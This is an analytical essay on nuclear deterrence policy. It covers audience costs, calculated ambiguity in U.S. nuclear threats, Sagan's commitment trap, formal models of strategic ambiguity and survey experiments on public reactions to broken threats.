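### Four doubts about audience costs

Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders give up little by keeping threats vague, because the theory that explicit threats create large audience costs depends on four assumptions that seldom hold.

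Audience cost theory requires leaders who want to bind themselves to their threats. If a leader warns only of unspecified harm at an unspecified time, the public has nothing definite to hold the leader to, and nearly all leaders seem to prefer that. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz had already defended the theory by arguing that it predicts few punished bluffs, because when audience costs are higher, leaders will make only the threats they expect to succeed. His point is fair but limited. As Snyder and Borghard reply, a threat that carries no risk of punishment has no effect under the theory, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so the punishment should sometimes be visible.

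Voters may also care much more about a leader's actions than about whether they match the leader's words. Voters who never wanted a war would be relieved to see a threat dropped, while those who did want one would resent a retreat even if the leader had made no threat. Britain's 1898 confrontation with France over Fashoda, on the Nile, shows how hard it is to tell anger at a retreat from anger at a broken threat. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which seemed to make it harder for the government to back down. But news of the French advance had already infuriated the public, and hard-liners in the cabinet were already pressing him to stand firm.

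The best evidence that voters do care about consistency comes from survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007. His respondents disapproved of empty threats even after he accounted for their policy views, and their reasons included inconsistency and lost credibility. Snyder and Borghard answer that a survey draws respondents' attention to the empty threat, which news coverage of a real crisis may not do.

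A leader who gives way to a challenge can look weak without having threatened anything. Schelling observed that someone who publicly declines an invitation to play chicken has already played. On this view, a leader who retreats loses prestige mainly because the public cares about national honour, and an explicit threat adds little to the loss. But Fearon counts only what the threat adds as an audience cost, and even a small addition can decide whether a leader fights. Suppose that, without a threat, retreating would do a leader 30 units of harm through lost prestige and fighting would do 35. The leader retreats. If an explicit threat adds 10 to the harm of retreating, the leader fights. The same threat would not change the decision if fighting did 1,000 units of harm. There is also some evidence that the wording of a nuclear threat matters. In a survey experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf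 (2024), Americans disapproved of a leader who backed down after an explicit threat but not of one who backed down after an ambiguous threat.

The last assumption is that the target understands that voters may punish a leader who retreats from a public threat. A dictator facing an American threat would have to find out what American voters think, then judge how likely they are to punish a retreat and whether the president fears them. Psychological research casts doubt on this assumption, because people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to attribute its behaviour to character rather than pressure. One could answer that the dictator only has to notice that leaders who make blunt public threats usually carry them out.

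If a dictator doesn't notice a president's explicit threat, the president's own public may still punish the president for backing down. The threat then makes war more likely without making the dictator any more cautious.

### Avoiding the wrong war

Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, extends the argument from threats to nearly every method Schelling described for making retreat impossible or painful. These include creating a risk of accidental war, signing alliance treaties, making public commitments, stationing a few soldiers abroad as a tripwire, feigning madness and handing the decision to a machine. He argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into a war they would rather stay out of when the time came.

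Much of Reiter's evidence consists of cases where leaders seem bound to act but aren't. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language, which lets a member stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. He rejects the usual account of American soldiers in Berlin as a tripwire, and writes that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe for that purpose. The Soviet Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, did not give computers the ability to start a nuclear war. Reiter allows exceptions, such as Lyndon Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam.

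Reiter argues that leaders avoid some methods of tying their hands because those methods would bind them, and that leaders who do tie their hands leave themselves as much room as they can. He does not claim that tying hands never works or that states never do it. His argument is therefore compatible with explicit threats being more credible than ambiguous ones. It explains why leaders might not want the extra credibility, since it may be wise to keep the freedom to back down even if that means losing more confrontations.

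### Doubt as a deterrent

So far, ambiguity has seemed to require leaders to give up some credibility for some safety. Other writers think they give up little, because the mere possibility of nuclear war is frightening enough.

McGeorge Bundy described what he called existential deterrence in The New York Review of Books in June 1983. On this view, the choice between an explicit and an ambiguous threat hardly matters, because neither promises nor denials can remove an attacker's doubt about whether the victim would fire back.

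Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), call this the passive school of thought about nuclear weapons in a crisis. But a state that relies on the background danger cannot increase it when an important interest is at stake. The danger also restrains a defender who is considering escalation, as well as an attacker.

Schelling proposed a more active method, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. He pictured two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff, each wanting the other to give in. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the rope would drag both down. But the edge is a curved slope of loose gravel, and a climber can step down it or stand on one foot. Each such move adds a small chance of an accidental fall. The climber who cares less about the dispute will give in first.

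This can be put as a simple condition. Write *v* for what a state gains if its opponent gives in, *W* for what it loses in a nuclear war and *r* for the risk of war. If it expects the opponent to give in afterwards, the state will accept the risk as long as

(1 − *r*) × *v* > *r* × *W*, or equivalently *r* < *v* / (*v* + *W*)

Suppose each side rates the harm from a nuclear war at 1,000. A state that values the prize at 20 will accept about a 2% risk of war, and one that values it at 50 will accept nearly 5%. The more determined state can win by raising the risk to 3%, without threatening to start a nuclear war on purpose. But the risk accumulates the longer the crisis lasts. A 2% chance of war each week adds up to an 18% chance over ten weeks.

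### Ambiguous words and real danger

Schelling wrote that the uncertainty in his method "must come from somewhere outside of the threatener's control", but a vague statement leaves the threatener in control. When Perry declined to say how the United States would answer a chemical attack, foreign generals could not be sure what a president would decide. The president was still free to decide, and the testimony did not make any nuclear weapon more likely to go off by accident.

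During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. Those flights created a real danger without anyone making a statement. Schelling's purest example of a threat that leaves something to chance was a fighter buzzing another aircraft, which risks a collision that neither government has ordered. Russian aircraft have buzzed NATO forces in recent years. According to a commentary from the Estonian research centre ICDS (2026), such acts are not explicit nuclear threats but do make events seem harder to control.

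A government can make an explicit threat while its forces are idle, or a vague one while its bombers are in the air. This complicates the historical evidence, because when an opponent gives way after a vague warning during a nuclear alert, the alert may be the reason.

Reiter, however, finds that states never deliberately create a risk of accidental war to gain an advantage, that such wars have almost never happened since 1945, and that fear of them has almost never made an opponent back down. The absence of accidental wars is only limited evidence that the risk was low. If thirty crises had each carried a 2% chance of one, there would still have been a 55% chance of getting through them all. His stronger evidence is the archival record of how leaders behaved, from which he concludes that even the crises over Berlin and Cuba were much less dangerous than most people believe.

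### Someone must still choose to launch

A more basic problem, Pauly and McDermott argue, is that a collision, a false alarm or even the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon does not start a nuclear war by itself. Unless a machine has taken over the decision, a person must still choose to fire. In their version of the cliff analogy, a climber who slips will probably land on a ledge, perhaps injured but able to decide what to do next. Jumping from the ledge would be just as irrational as jumping from the top. So the risk of an accident can't explain why the other climber should be afraid if both are sure to act sensibly afterward.

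Robert Powell made a similar point in 1985, when he wrote that the threat that leaves something to chance depends on a particular irrational act. If nobody would commit that act, the threat leaves nothing to chance. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* makes the related objection that the standard theory needs leaders to be rational when others are deterring them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

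Pauly and McDermott accept that chance plays a role but attribute much of it to the people who make the decisions. Accidents are dangerous because frightened or angry people must then decide how to respond. A leader may panic, want revenge or mistake a false alarm for an attack. In some cases a commander will decide instead, with prior permission to fire or without it. A threat of suicidal retaliation can therefore be credible even though carrying it out would be irrational, because neither side knows how the other's leader will react under that strain.

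Schelling's account allows for emotion more than their criticism suggests. He listed "imperfection in the machinery of decision" among the possible sources of chance, and they take panic and madness from the same list. They illustrate their theory with historical cases but do not test how often emotion has affected nuclear decisions.

Their argument still gives opponents a reason to worry about ambiguous threats. A leader who says that all options are open may be telling the truth, because they don't know what they would do after a chemical attack on their troops. They might use nuclear weapons then even if they don't intend to now. The argument also weakens explicit threats a little, because a leader who promised nuclear retaliation in a calm moment may be unable to go through with it.

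### A model in which ambiguity is the best policy

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model when a state does best to leave others unsure whether it has advanced weapons. Their main question is whether a large power should want inspectors to find out.

A small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may or may not succeed. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the large power decides whether to attack. The small power does not know whether the large power's leader is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove will not attack, and a hawk will attack even if the small power is probably armed. An opportunist will attack if the small power is unarmed but would rather not attack an armed one.

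It might seem that a small power with weapons would always show them, to scare off the opportunist. What stops it is a small chance that the small power is what the model calls a crazy type, which might pass its weapons to terrorists. Showing the weapons could make the large power suspect this and attack to remove them. Ambiguity can therefore last only if

*e* < *c* < *z*

Here *c* is the damage the weapons would do to an attacker. The harm from leaving the small power armed is *e* when the large power has only its initial estimate of the chance that the small power is crazy, and *z* when it is certain that the small power is crazy. The left-hand inequality means that the weapons normally discourage an attack, while the right-hand one means that they give the large power reason to attack if it becomes convinced that the small power is crazy.

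An example with invented numbers shows why ambiguity can lead to fewer weapons. Suppose the large power's leader has a 40% chance of being a dove, a 50% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk. If attacked, the small power loses 100 if it is unarmed and 50 if it can defend itself with the weapons. The weapons programme costs 10 and succeeds half the time. The chance that the small power is crazy is small enough to ignore.

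If inspectors will reveal the result, weapons save the small power 100 by deterring an opportunist and 50 by making a hawk's attack less severe. A successful programme is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 55. Allowing for the chance of failure, the programme is worth 27.5, well above what the small power must invest, so it goes ahead.

Without inspections, the large power cannot see whether the small power is armed, so actually having the weapons does not deter an attack. It only reduces the harm if one happens. If doubt has already reduced the chance of attack to 30%, a successful programme is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15, or 7.5 after allowing for the chance that the programme fails. That is less than the programme costs, so the small power does not pursue it.

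The doubt lasts, however, only if small powers sometimes arm themselves. If they never did, every opportunist would attack, the chance of attack would rise to 60% and the programme would be worth investing in again. With these numbers, the two sides reach a balance when the chance of attack is 40%. The small power is then indifferent about investing, and it invests only some of the time. Baliga and Sjöström call this protection "deterrence by doubt". They cite Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

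Hawks and doves in the large power both prefer ambiguity to full disclosure. They already know what they will do, so they don't need to find out whether the small power is armed, and they want it to have as few weapons as possible. Opportunists may want inspections, hoping to find the small power unarmed, but demanding them gives it more reason to arm. The small power can lose from ambiguity if opportunists too often attack it, wrongly believing it is unarmed.

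This result does not carry over directly to threats of nuclear use. The benefit in the model is that fewer states build nuclear weapons, but nobody doubts that Russia and the United States have them, and both have had them for decades. The inspectors in the model also provide proof, while inspectors who can count a state's missiles still cannot verify that its president would fire one. The target of an explicit nuclear threat therefore has to judge for itself whether to believe it.

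## Whether ambiguous threats also bind the leader who makes them

Leaders keep their threats ambiguous partly so that they can back out of them. In *The Commitment Trap*, Sagan argues that American hints of nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks leave less room to back out than officials think. He reasons that if a hint makes retaliation more believable, it does so by making it harder for the president not to retaliate.

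### Hawks and doves

In 2000, Sagan described two camps arguing over calculated ambiguity. One, which he calls deterrence hawks, believed that nuclear threats, clear or vague, were an effective and sometimes necessary way to prevent chemical and biological attacks. They also believed that these threats did not encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons, because governments built them in response to dangers in their own region.

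Nonproliferation doves disagreed on both points. They thought the threats lacked credibility because they found it inconceivable that a president would order a nuclear strike except in response to a nuclear attack. They also thought the threats made nuclear weapons look useful and legitimate. The arms control lawyer George Bunn asked how anyone could persuade much weaker countries that they did not need nuclear weapons if the United States, which had the best conventional forces in the world, still insisted that it needed them against a chemical attack.

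Sagan found contradictions in both positions. The hawks believed a vague American threat could influence a government considering the use of nerve gas, but not a government considering whether to build a nuclear bomb. The doves thought vague threats weren't credible, yet many of them relied on existential deterrence, which requires no threat at all. He judged each camp half right, since the threats could both deter attacks and encourage proliferation. In *The Case for No First Use* (2009), Sagan cites India as an example of American influence, because he thinks it was copying the United States and other nuclear powers when it adopted the option of a nuclear response to chemical and biological attacks in 2003.

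Neither camp had asked whether the threats made the United States itself more likely to use nuclear weapons. This became Sagan's main question.

### From a hint to a commitment

A threat can change only the last of Sagan's five sources of credibility, the reputation that the president would lose by not following through. For the other four, Sagan relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between signals, which a deceiver can send as easily as anyone, and indices, which are harder to fake. A speech calling an American base vital is only a signal, while the number of troops stationed there is an index of how much the base matters.

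The risk to the president's reputation is different because the statement itself creates it. A president who has said nothing can answer a chemical attack with conventional bombing without breaking a commitment. After a nuclear threat, the same bombing may look like a retreat to voters and foreign governments. This is why Sagan writes that a president's threat "does not just reflect a commitment to retaliate; it creates a commitment". Because the threat causes both the adversary's fear and the pressure on the president, the United States cannot increase one without increasing the other.

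Sagan thinks it unlikely that any president would answer a very small chemical attack with nuclear weapons, but believes that a sense of commitment could tip the decision toward using them after a serious one.

His claim that a threat can change only the last item is probably too strict. In Fearon's signalling model, leaders who care little about a dispute avoid threats that would be damaging to abandon. If that is right, making such a threat is also evidence that the president cares about the dispute. Some of the added credibility would then come from the fact that presidents who make these threats were already more willing to retaliate, and that part would not make nuclear use more likely.

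### Whether there is a promise to break

In Martin and Sagan's *Correspondence* (2001), the political scientist Susan Martin challenged the reputational part of the argument. She argued that a state harms its reputation by failing to carry out the punishment it threatened, not by using a different weapon to do so. If she is right, the conventional response that Perry's wording left open would fully carry out the threat.

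In the *Correspondence*, Sagan argued that a president's reputation for following through would seem to be at stake whether the threat was clear or ambiguous. But Martin's objection is much stronger against ambiguous threats, because a president who has only hinted at nuclear weapons can present conventional bombing as the promised response, while one who has named them cannot. Sagan's main historical example is Kennedy's belief that his vague warnings about Cuba obliged him to act. This fits Martin's argument as well as Sagan's, because Kennedy did not feel obliged to use a particular weapon. The Americans surveyed by Smetana and colleagues also reacted much as Martin would expect.

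Her argument is weaker if the conventional response disappoints people. After an attack that killed 50,000 civilians, allies might not accept a few weeks of bombing as "absolutely overwhelming", especially if American officials had spent years hinting at something worse.

The French analyst Bruno Tertrais raised a related objection after Sagan's 2009 article, during an exchange in the journal *Survival* (Halperin, Tertrais and colleagues, *The Case for No First Use*). He asked how there could be a trap when nobody had promised a nuclear response, since calculated ambiguity was meant to avoid that promise. He also could not believe that a president would take the gravest military decision by any Western leader since 1945 for the sake of reputation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009) quotes the passage.

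If Tertrais is right about reputation, explicit threats do not bind presidents either. His doubt is most plausible when the adversary could retaliate by destroying American cities. The countries that most worried Washington in the 1990s had chemical weapons but no nuclear ones, so a president would have risked much less by striking them, and reputation could have mattered more to the decision.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that Sagan did not challenge this objection in his reply, so it answered on his behalf. It noted that Tertrais also opposed a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because allies such as Japan might stop trusting American protection and build their own nuclear weapons. If reputation matters that much to allies, the Center suggested, it could also put immense pressure on a president after a North Korean chemical attack on Japan. It could,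 but Martin's point applies here too. The United States would have to defend Japan, but it could do so with conventional weapons.

Sagan wrote in 2000 that the risk of commitment depends largely on what American leaders think adversaries and allies believe, regardless of what the Americans meant. A president could therefore feel bound to carry out an ambiguous threat without having promised anything.

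Tertrais's argument also raises the question of why an adversary would fear a threat that commits nobody. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group that favours calculated ambiguity, answers that an attacker must bet both that the United States will not respond with nuclear weapons and that the attack will succeed against conventional forces. An imprecise threat may be credible enough to deter even if nuclear use is not Washington's preferred response. On this view, a threat can frighten an adversary without changing what the president would do, because the adversary may overestimate the danger, a possibility that Sagan's argument hardly allows for.

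In *Scott Sagan's Introductory Statement at the Sagan-Payne debate* (2010), Sagan conceded that threatening something one has no intention of doing can add "a thin sliver of deterrence strength". But if the attack comes anyway, he said, the state either makes its future threats less credible by not following through or risks the commitment trap. This claim is more cautious than the one he made in 2000, because it allows that a president might back down and accept the loss of credibility.

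### Officials who say too much

Calculated ambiguity also requires officials to choose their words carefully, and Sagan collected examples of Clinton administration officials who did not. Perry's written testimony of March 1996 was suitably vague, but in his spoken testimony he told senators that the ability to retaliate with conventional weapons was "no longer a necessary element" in countering chemical weapons, which implied that the United States would rely on nuclear ones.

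A month later Harold Smith, a Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, said that US conventional weapons could not destroy a suspected chemical weapons plant that Libya was building underground at Tarhunah. He said the B-61 bomb would be "the nuclear weapon of choice", which hinted at a nuclear strike before Libya had attacked anyone. After an outcry, the Pentagon ended this attempt to keep Libya guessing by announcing that it was not considering nuclear weapons against the plant.

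In 1998 General Eugene Habiger, the head of US Strategic Command, told reporters that under American policy "nuclear weapons will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. Habiger later tried to restore the official ambiguity, but the press reported only the blunter statement. That November an unnamed senior official warned that the United States would "obliterate Iraq" if Saddam Hussein even tried to use such weapons.

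Sagan worries that a subordinate's careless remark could commit a president. The examples show that Washington had trouble staying ambiguous. They are weaker evidence that careless remarks bind presidents, because no attack followed that would have forced a president to choose whether to act on them. The Pentagon disowned Smith's remark about Libya roughly two weeks after he made it.

Declared policy can also affect a president's choices through military planning. Sagan points out that American officers routinely use public statements of nuclear policy to help interpret their classified instructions. In 2005 the Joint Chiefs of Staff drafted a nuclear doctrine that quoted the Bush administration's policy documents at length. It listed situations in which commanders might ask the president for a nuclear strike, including one in which an adversary merely intended to use weapons of mass destruction.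 Sixteen members of Congress protested, and the Pentagon eventually cancelled the publication. Sagan could not tell whether the Pentagon also changed the underlying plans. Whether or not reputation is at stake, a president may find it easier to choose a nuclear strike when a plan for one is ready.

### The overall chance of nuclear use

In his 2009 article, Sagan wrote that "unless such threats work 100% of the time", calculated ambiguity makes the United States more likely to use nuclear weapons first. This doesn't follow, because the overall chance of nuclear use is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the president uses nuclear weapons after one. A threat lowers the chance of an attack and, if Sagan is right, raises the chance of a nuclear response, so the overall chance could fall even if threats sometimes fail.

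The figures below are invented, and they leave aside nuclear strikes made before any attack.

| Policy | Chance of attack | Chance of nuclear use after an attack | Overall chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Ambiguous threat | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| Explicit threat that deters well | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Explicit threat that deters less well | 10% | 30% | 3% |

The ambiguous threat halves the chance of an attack but makes nuclear use after an attack 2.4 times as likely, so the overall chance of nuclear use rises. The explicit threat makes nuclear use after an attack six times as likely, so it lowers the overall chance only if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than a factor of six, which here means to below about 6.7%. Neither explicit threat deters every attack, but one of them makes nuclear use less likely than silence would.

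Sagan's premises therefore guarantee a higher risk only when deterrence has already failed. He was more careful about this in 2000 than in 2009. In the earlier work, he wrote that threats were certain to have a positive overall effect only if they always succeeded, and that anything less called for a "more difficult net assessment". He also admitted that nobody had the evidence to measure how much American threats deterred particular adversaries.

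The result also changes if Martin is right. Suppose the ambiguous threat still halves the chance of an attack, because the adversary fears some devastating response, but the president feels free to make that response conventional. The chance of nuclear use after an attack then stays at 5%, and the overall chance of nuclear use falls to 1%.

A government also has to weigh the chemical attacks the threat would prevent. In a hundred crises like the one in the table, an ambiguous threat would prevent 20 chemical attacks and add 0.4 nuclear uses, or one for every 50 attacks prevented. If the purpose is to minimise harm, the threat is worth making only if a nuclear strike does less than 50 times as much harm as a chemical attack.

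Sagan thinks a nuclear strike would do very great harm, even if the weapon was small and the target remote. It would be the first nuclear attack since 1945, and he expects that many countries able to build nuclear weapons would reconsider their decision not to. He cites an estimate that thirty countries could build them within a few years of deciding to. During the 1991 Gulf War, Rajiv Gandhi, then leader of India's Congress Party, publicly supported testing and deploying Indian nuclear weapons if the United States used its own. The defence analyst David Gompert argued instead that nuclear retaliation for a biological attack would make anyone less likely to use weapons of mass destruction again, at least against the United States. There is little evidence to settle this because no country has used a nuclear weapon for so long.

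### Attacks that a threat may miss or cause

Most advocates of nuclear threats, Sagan complains, assume that they will fail only against enemies who are irrational or suicidal. He describes several ways in which a sensible government could believe a nuclear threat and chemical or biological weapons could still be used:

- The threat comes after the government has decided to attack.
- The government keeps the attack small, hoping to stay below the level that would bring a nuclear response.
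- The government expects to remain unidentified, perhaps because a biological attack can look like a natural outbreak of disease.
- The government wants the United States to blame and attack one of its rivals.
- An officer uses the weapons without permission, or fires them after a false report of a nuclear attack.

The last possibility is the most troubling for defenders of the policy because nuclear threats might make it more likely. A ruler who fears that an American nuclear strike will destroy the capital has reason to authorize field commanders in advance to use chemical or biological weapons if the capital is hit. Strategic Command's ambiguity about timing could add to this fear. In a 1995 report, it wrote that the United States should be ambiguous about its "response (or preemption)", which implied that the United States might strike before any attack.

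This kind of delegation makes mistakes more dangerous. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft bombed an Iraqi ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that both the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. Ten days later, a British commando reportedly saw a huge conventional bomb explode and announced over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". An Iraqi officer with missiles and standing orders could have drawn the same conclusion.

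Some evidence suggests that Iraq did delegate authority. Iraqi officials later said that a special missile unit could fire chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad. But Saddam Hussein had already told visiting American senators in April 1990, before he invaded Kuwait, about similar orders for responding to an Israeli nuclear attack. The American warnings of January 1991 cannot have caused orders he had announced nine months earlier. Sagan himself lists other reasons a ruler might delegate, including fear of assassination or of heavy conventional bombing.

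If accidents caused by threats added only three percentage points to the chance of an attack, that chance would rise from 5% to 8% under the explicit threat that deters well. If the president could not tell that the attack was a mistake, the overall chance of nuclear use would rise from 1.5% to 2.4%, which is higher than with no threat.

### Conventional retaliation and denial

Sagan proposed in 2000 that the United States be clear about a response it would be willing to carry out. He argued that American leaders should declare "loudly and often" that they don't need nuclear weapons to punish a chemical or biological attack, and that conventional retaliation will be "certain, swift, and devastating". These declarations would still bind the president, but to conventional war.

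He also thought the declaration would remind adversaries that the nuclear arsenal existed without threatening to use it. The United States could more credibly threaten to try enemy leaders as war criminals if it did not claim the right to break its own promises about nuclear use. Officials would also find a plain policy easier to repeat correctly. A president might consider nuclear retaliation despite earlier statements in only one case, a biological attack that killed thousands in a city, and he thought adversaries would fear nuclear retaliation in that case whatever the United States had declared.

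Sagan accepted that the United States would lose some deterrence. In the table's terms, a conventional threat might leave a 25% chance of attack and a 5% chance of nuclear use after an attack, so the overall chance of nuclear use would be 1.25%. Over a hundred crises, that means five more chemical attacks and about one fewer nuclear use than with the ambiguous threat.

The Obama administration partly adopted this approach in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and threatened them with a "devastating" conventional response if they used chemical or biological weapons. Keith Payne, a co-founder of the National Institute for Public Policy, had warned that removing the nuclear threat might encourage such attacks. Sagan replied that he could not see how a promise of devastating retaliation,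 with the leaders responsible held to account, would encourage anyone.

The 2022 review still left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks that could do "strategic-level damage", which many people took to mean biological or cyber attacks. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Sagan proposes that the United States abandon calculated ambiguity and threaten nuclear retaliation only for nuclear attacks. He argues that after a biological or cyber attack, it should use conventional weapons to destroy the perpetrators or their capabilities, with the aim of preventing a second attack rather than taking revenge.

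His case now rests mainly on law and ethics, and part of it is in tension with his earlier argument. He would base deterrence on threats to an enemy's armed forces and senior leaders instead of its cities, and he concedes that this can make leaders fear decapitation. In 2000 he warned that this fear could lead rulers to hand chemical and biological weapons to their field commanders. He says he would rather accept that risk than rely on threats against civilians, which an adversary might dismiss as bluffs.

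For the long term, Sagan recommends deterrence by denial, which means protecting people and infrastructure so well that no enemy could use biological or cyber weapons effectively. In the condition *p* > *G* / *C*, a threat of punishment works by raising *p* or *C*, while denial lowers *G*, the attacker's expected gain. If the attacker stands to lose 100 through retaliation, cutting the gain from 10 to 2 lowers the perceived chance of retaliation needed to deter from 10% to 2%. Denial doesn't require a president to threaten anything, and it also limits the damage from attackers who expect to stay anonymous or who fire by mistake. But it depends on defences good enough to discourage an enemy looking for gaps in them, and until those exist the United States would have to rely on the threat of conventional retaliation.

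## Experiments on the public of the threatening country

Fearon's case for explicit threats holds only if voters punish a leader who fails to carry one out, and Sagan's commitment trap arises only if a president expects similar punishment for not following through on a hint. Historians will seldom see this punishment if, as Schultz argued, leaders make only the threats they expect to succeed. Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researcher invents the crisis and randomly chooses which participants read about a broken threat.

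### How a survey measures an audience cost

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of this kind. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out by force, but the invasion went on and the president sent no troops. In both versions the invader won and no Americans fought, so the only difference was the broken threat. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation.

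The audience cost is the difference between the two groups:

disapproval after the empty threat − disapproval after staying out

The penalty for backing down was about 16 percentage points, after subtracting the disapproval a president would suffer just for not helping the victim. That disapproval is hard to separate out in a real case like Fashoda. Tomz also varied the invader's strength and motives and the American interests at stake. The penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions, grew when the president had escalated further before backing down, and was especially clear among politically active citizens.

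A 16-point penalty for backing down does not by itself commit a president to fighting. Trager points out that Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the political damage from going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down and 25 by fighting would still have a political reason to back down.

### Excuses, substitutes and dislike of force

Later experiments showed that leaders can reduce the penalty. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that respondents were more forgiving when the president explained the retreat by citing new information. Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing Up, Not Backing Down*, found that the penalty also shrank when the leader replaced the threatened action with a milder one, such as air strikes or economic sanctions instead of an invasion. Sending conventional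 bombers instead would be an obvious way out of a nuclear threat, but Lin-Greenberg tested only explicit threats.

The usual comparison also mixes two possible reasons for disapproval. A president who backs down has both threatened force and broken the threat, while a president who stays out has done neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the penalty for threatening force, which they called a belligerence cost, from the penalty for inconsistency. They did this by adding a third version of the story, in which the president threatens force and then uses it. Comparing this version with staying out gives the belligerence cost, and comparing it with backing down gives the inconsistency cost.

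*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* replicated well-known experiments in international relations (IR). It repeated the test in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 2,000 people for each comparison in each country. The table shows some of the results as changes in approval on a seven-point scale.

| Respondents | Total audience cost | Due to belligerence | Due to inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
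| Americans, original study | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| Americans, 2023 | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Germans, 2023 | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Nigerians, 2023 | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| All seven countries, 2023 | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |

People in all seven countries rated a leader lower for not following through on a threat, but they disagreed about whether the leader should get involved at all. Germans penalised involvement, Nigerians strongly rewarded it, and the average effect across countries was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Americans had switched from penalising involvement to rewarding it since the original study, possibly because the war in Ukraine had made staying out of an invasion less popular. The most dovish respondents took about half a point off a leader's rating for belligerence, while the most hawkish added nearly a whole point.

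Public disapproval gives a president a reason to carry out a nuclear threat only if voters would punish the president for backing down (the inconsistency cost). If voters disapprove of the threat itself, the president loses their support whether or not a strike follows.

If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* tested this with another survey of the same type. The president lost support both for breaking a promise to stay out and for breaking a threat, but lost more for breaking a threat. This lends some support to Sagan's proposal that presidents publicly commit themselves to a conventional response, since a president who had done so would presumably lose some public support for using nuclear weapons after all.

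In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), Nomikos doubts that respondents in these experiments are defending their country's reputation. Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis gave some Americans the standard story about a US president and others the same story about a named foreign leader. Both groups disapproved of the broken threat, although a foreign leader's bluff does not harm America's reputation. Nomikos concludes that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general. The two researchers also found that respondents judge the leader's competence, and that doubts about it reduced approval by 28%, far more than inconsistency did.

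The test with foreign leaders is mainly about why voters punish a president for being inconsistent, and the president loses those votes whatever the reason. The finding about competence is more damaging because it means the size of the penalty depends on how much the researcher tells people. Respondents told only that the president backed down will guess whether fighting would have worked, and their guesses affect their approval of the president.

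### Three messages about North Korea

None of these experiments involved nuclear threats. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf adapted the method in *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited* (2024, first published online in 2023) to test whether Americans would punish a president who hinted at nuclear retaliation and then did not use nuclear weapons. They recruited 1,001 American adults through the online platform Prolific, using quotas for gender and political identification.

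Each respondent read one of three social media posts by a fictional President Smith:

- In the version without a threat, Smith announces that the government has intelligence of an impending North Korean chemical attack.
- In the ambiguous version, Smith adds that the response to such an attack would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options would be on the table.
- In the explicit version, Smith says that the United States would strike back with "our powerful nuclear arsenal".

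The ambiguous post closely follows Perry's 1996 testimony, including the remark about an enemy foolish enough to use chemical weapons. Two days later in the story, North Korea attacks the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops at the local base. Smith orders a military response, nuclear for some respondents and conventional for the rest. The three messages and two responses made six groups. Respondents rated Smith's handling of the crisis on a seven-point scale and then said how much they themselves favoured using nuclear weapons.

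Write *A* for a group's approval. The audience cost of the ambiguous threat is

*A*(no threat, conventional response) − *A*(ambiguous threat, conventional response)

The commitment trap also requires that, once the president has made the threat, breaking it is less popular than carrying it out:

*A*(ambiguous threat, nuclear response) > *A*(ambiguous threat, conventional response)

Otherwise a president who worried about public opinion would do better to break the threat.

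Among the 476 respondents who read about a conventional response, those who had seen the ambiguous threat approved of Smith about as much as those who had seen no threat, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.627). Approval was significantly lower after the explicit threat than after the ambiguous one (*p* < 0.001). Americans therefore penalised a president who explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons and then did not use them.

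The second condition was not met either. Among the 332 respondents who had seen the ambiguous threat, those who read about a nuclear strike approved of Smith less than those who read about a conventional one (again *p* < 0.001). Neither threat made people more likely to favour nuclear use. On this evidence, a president who follows the polls after making an ambiguous nuclear threat would choose the conventional response.

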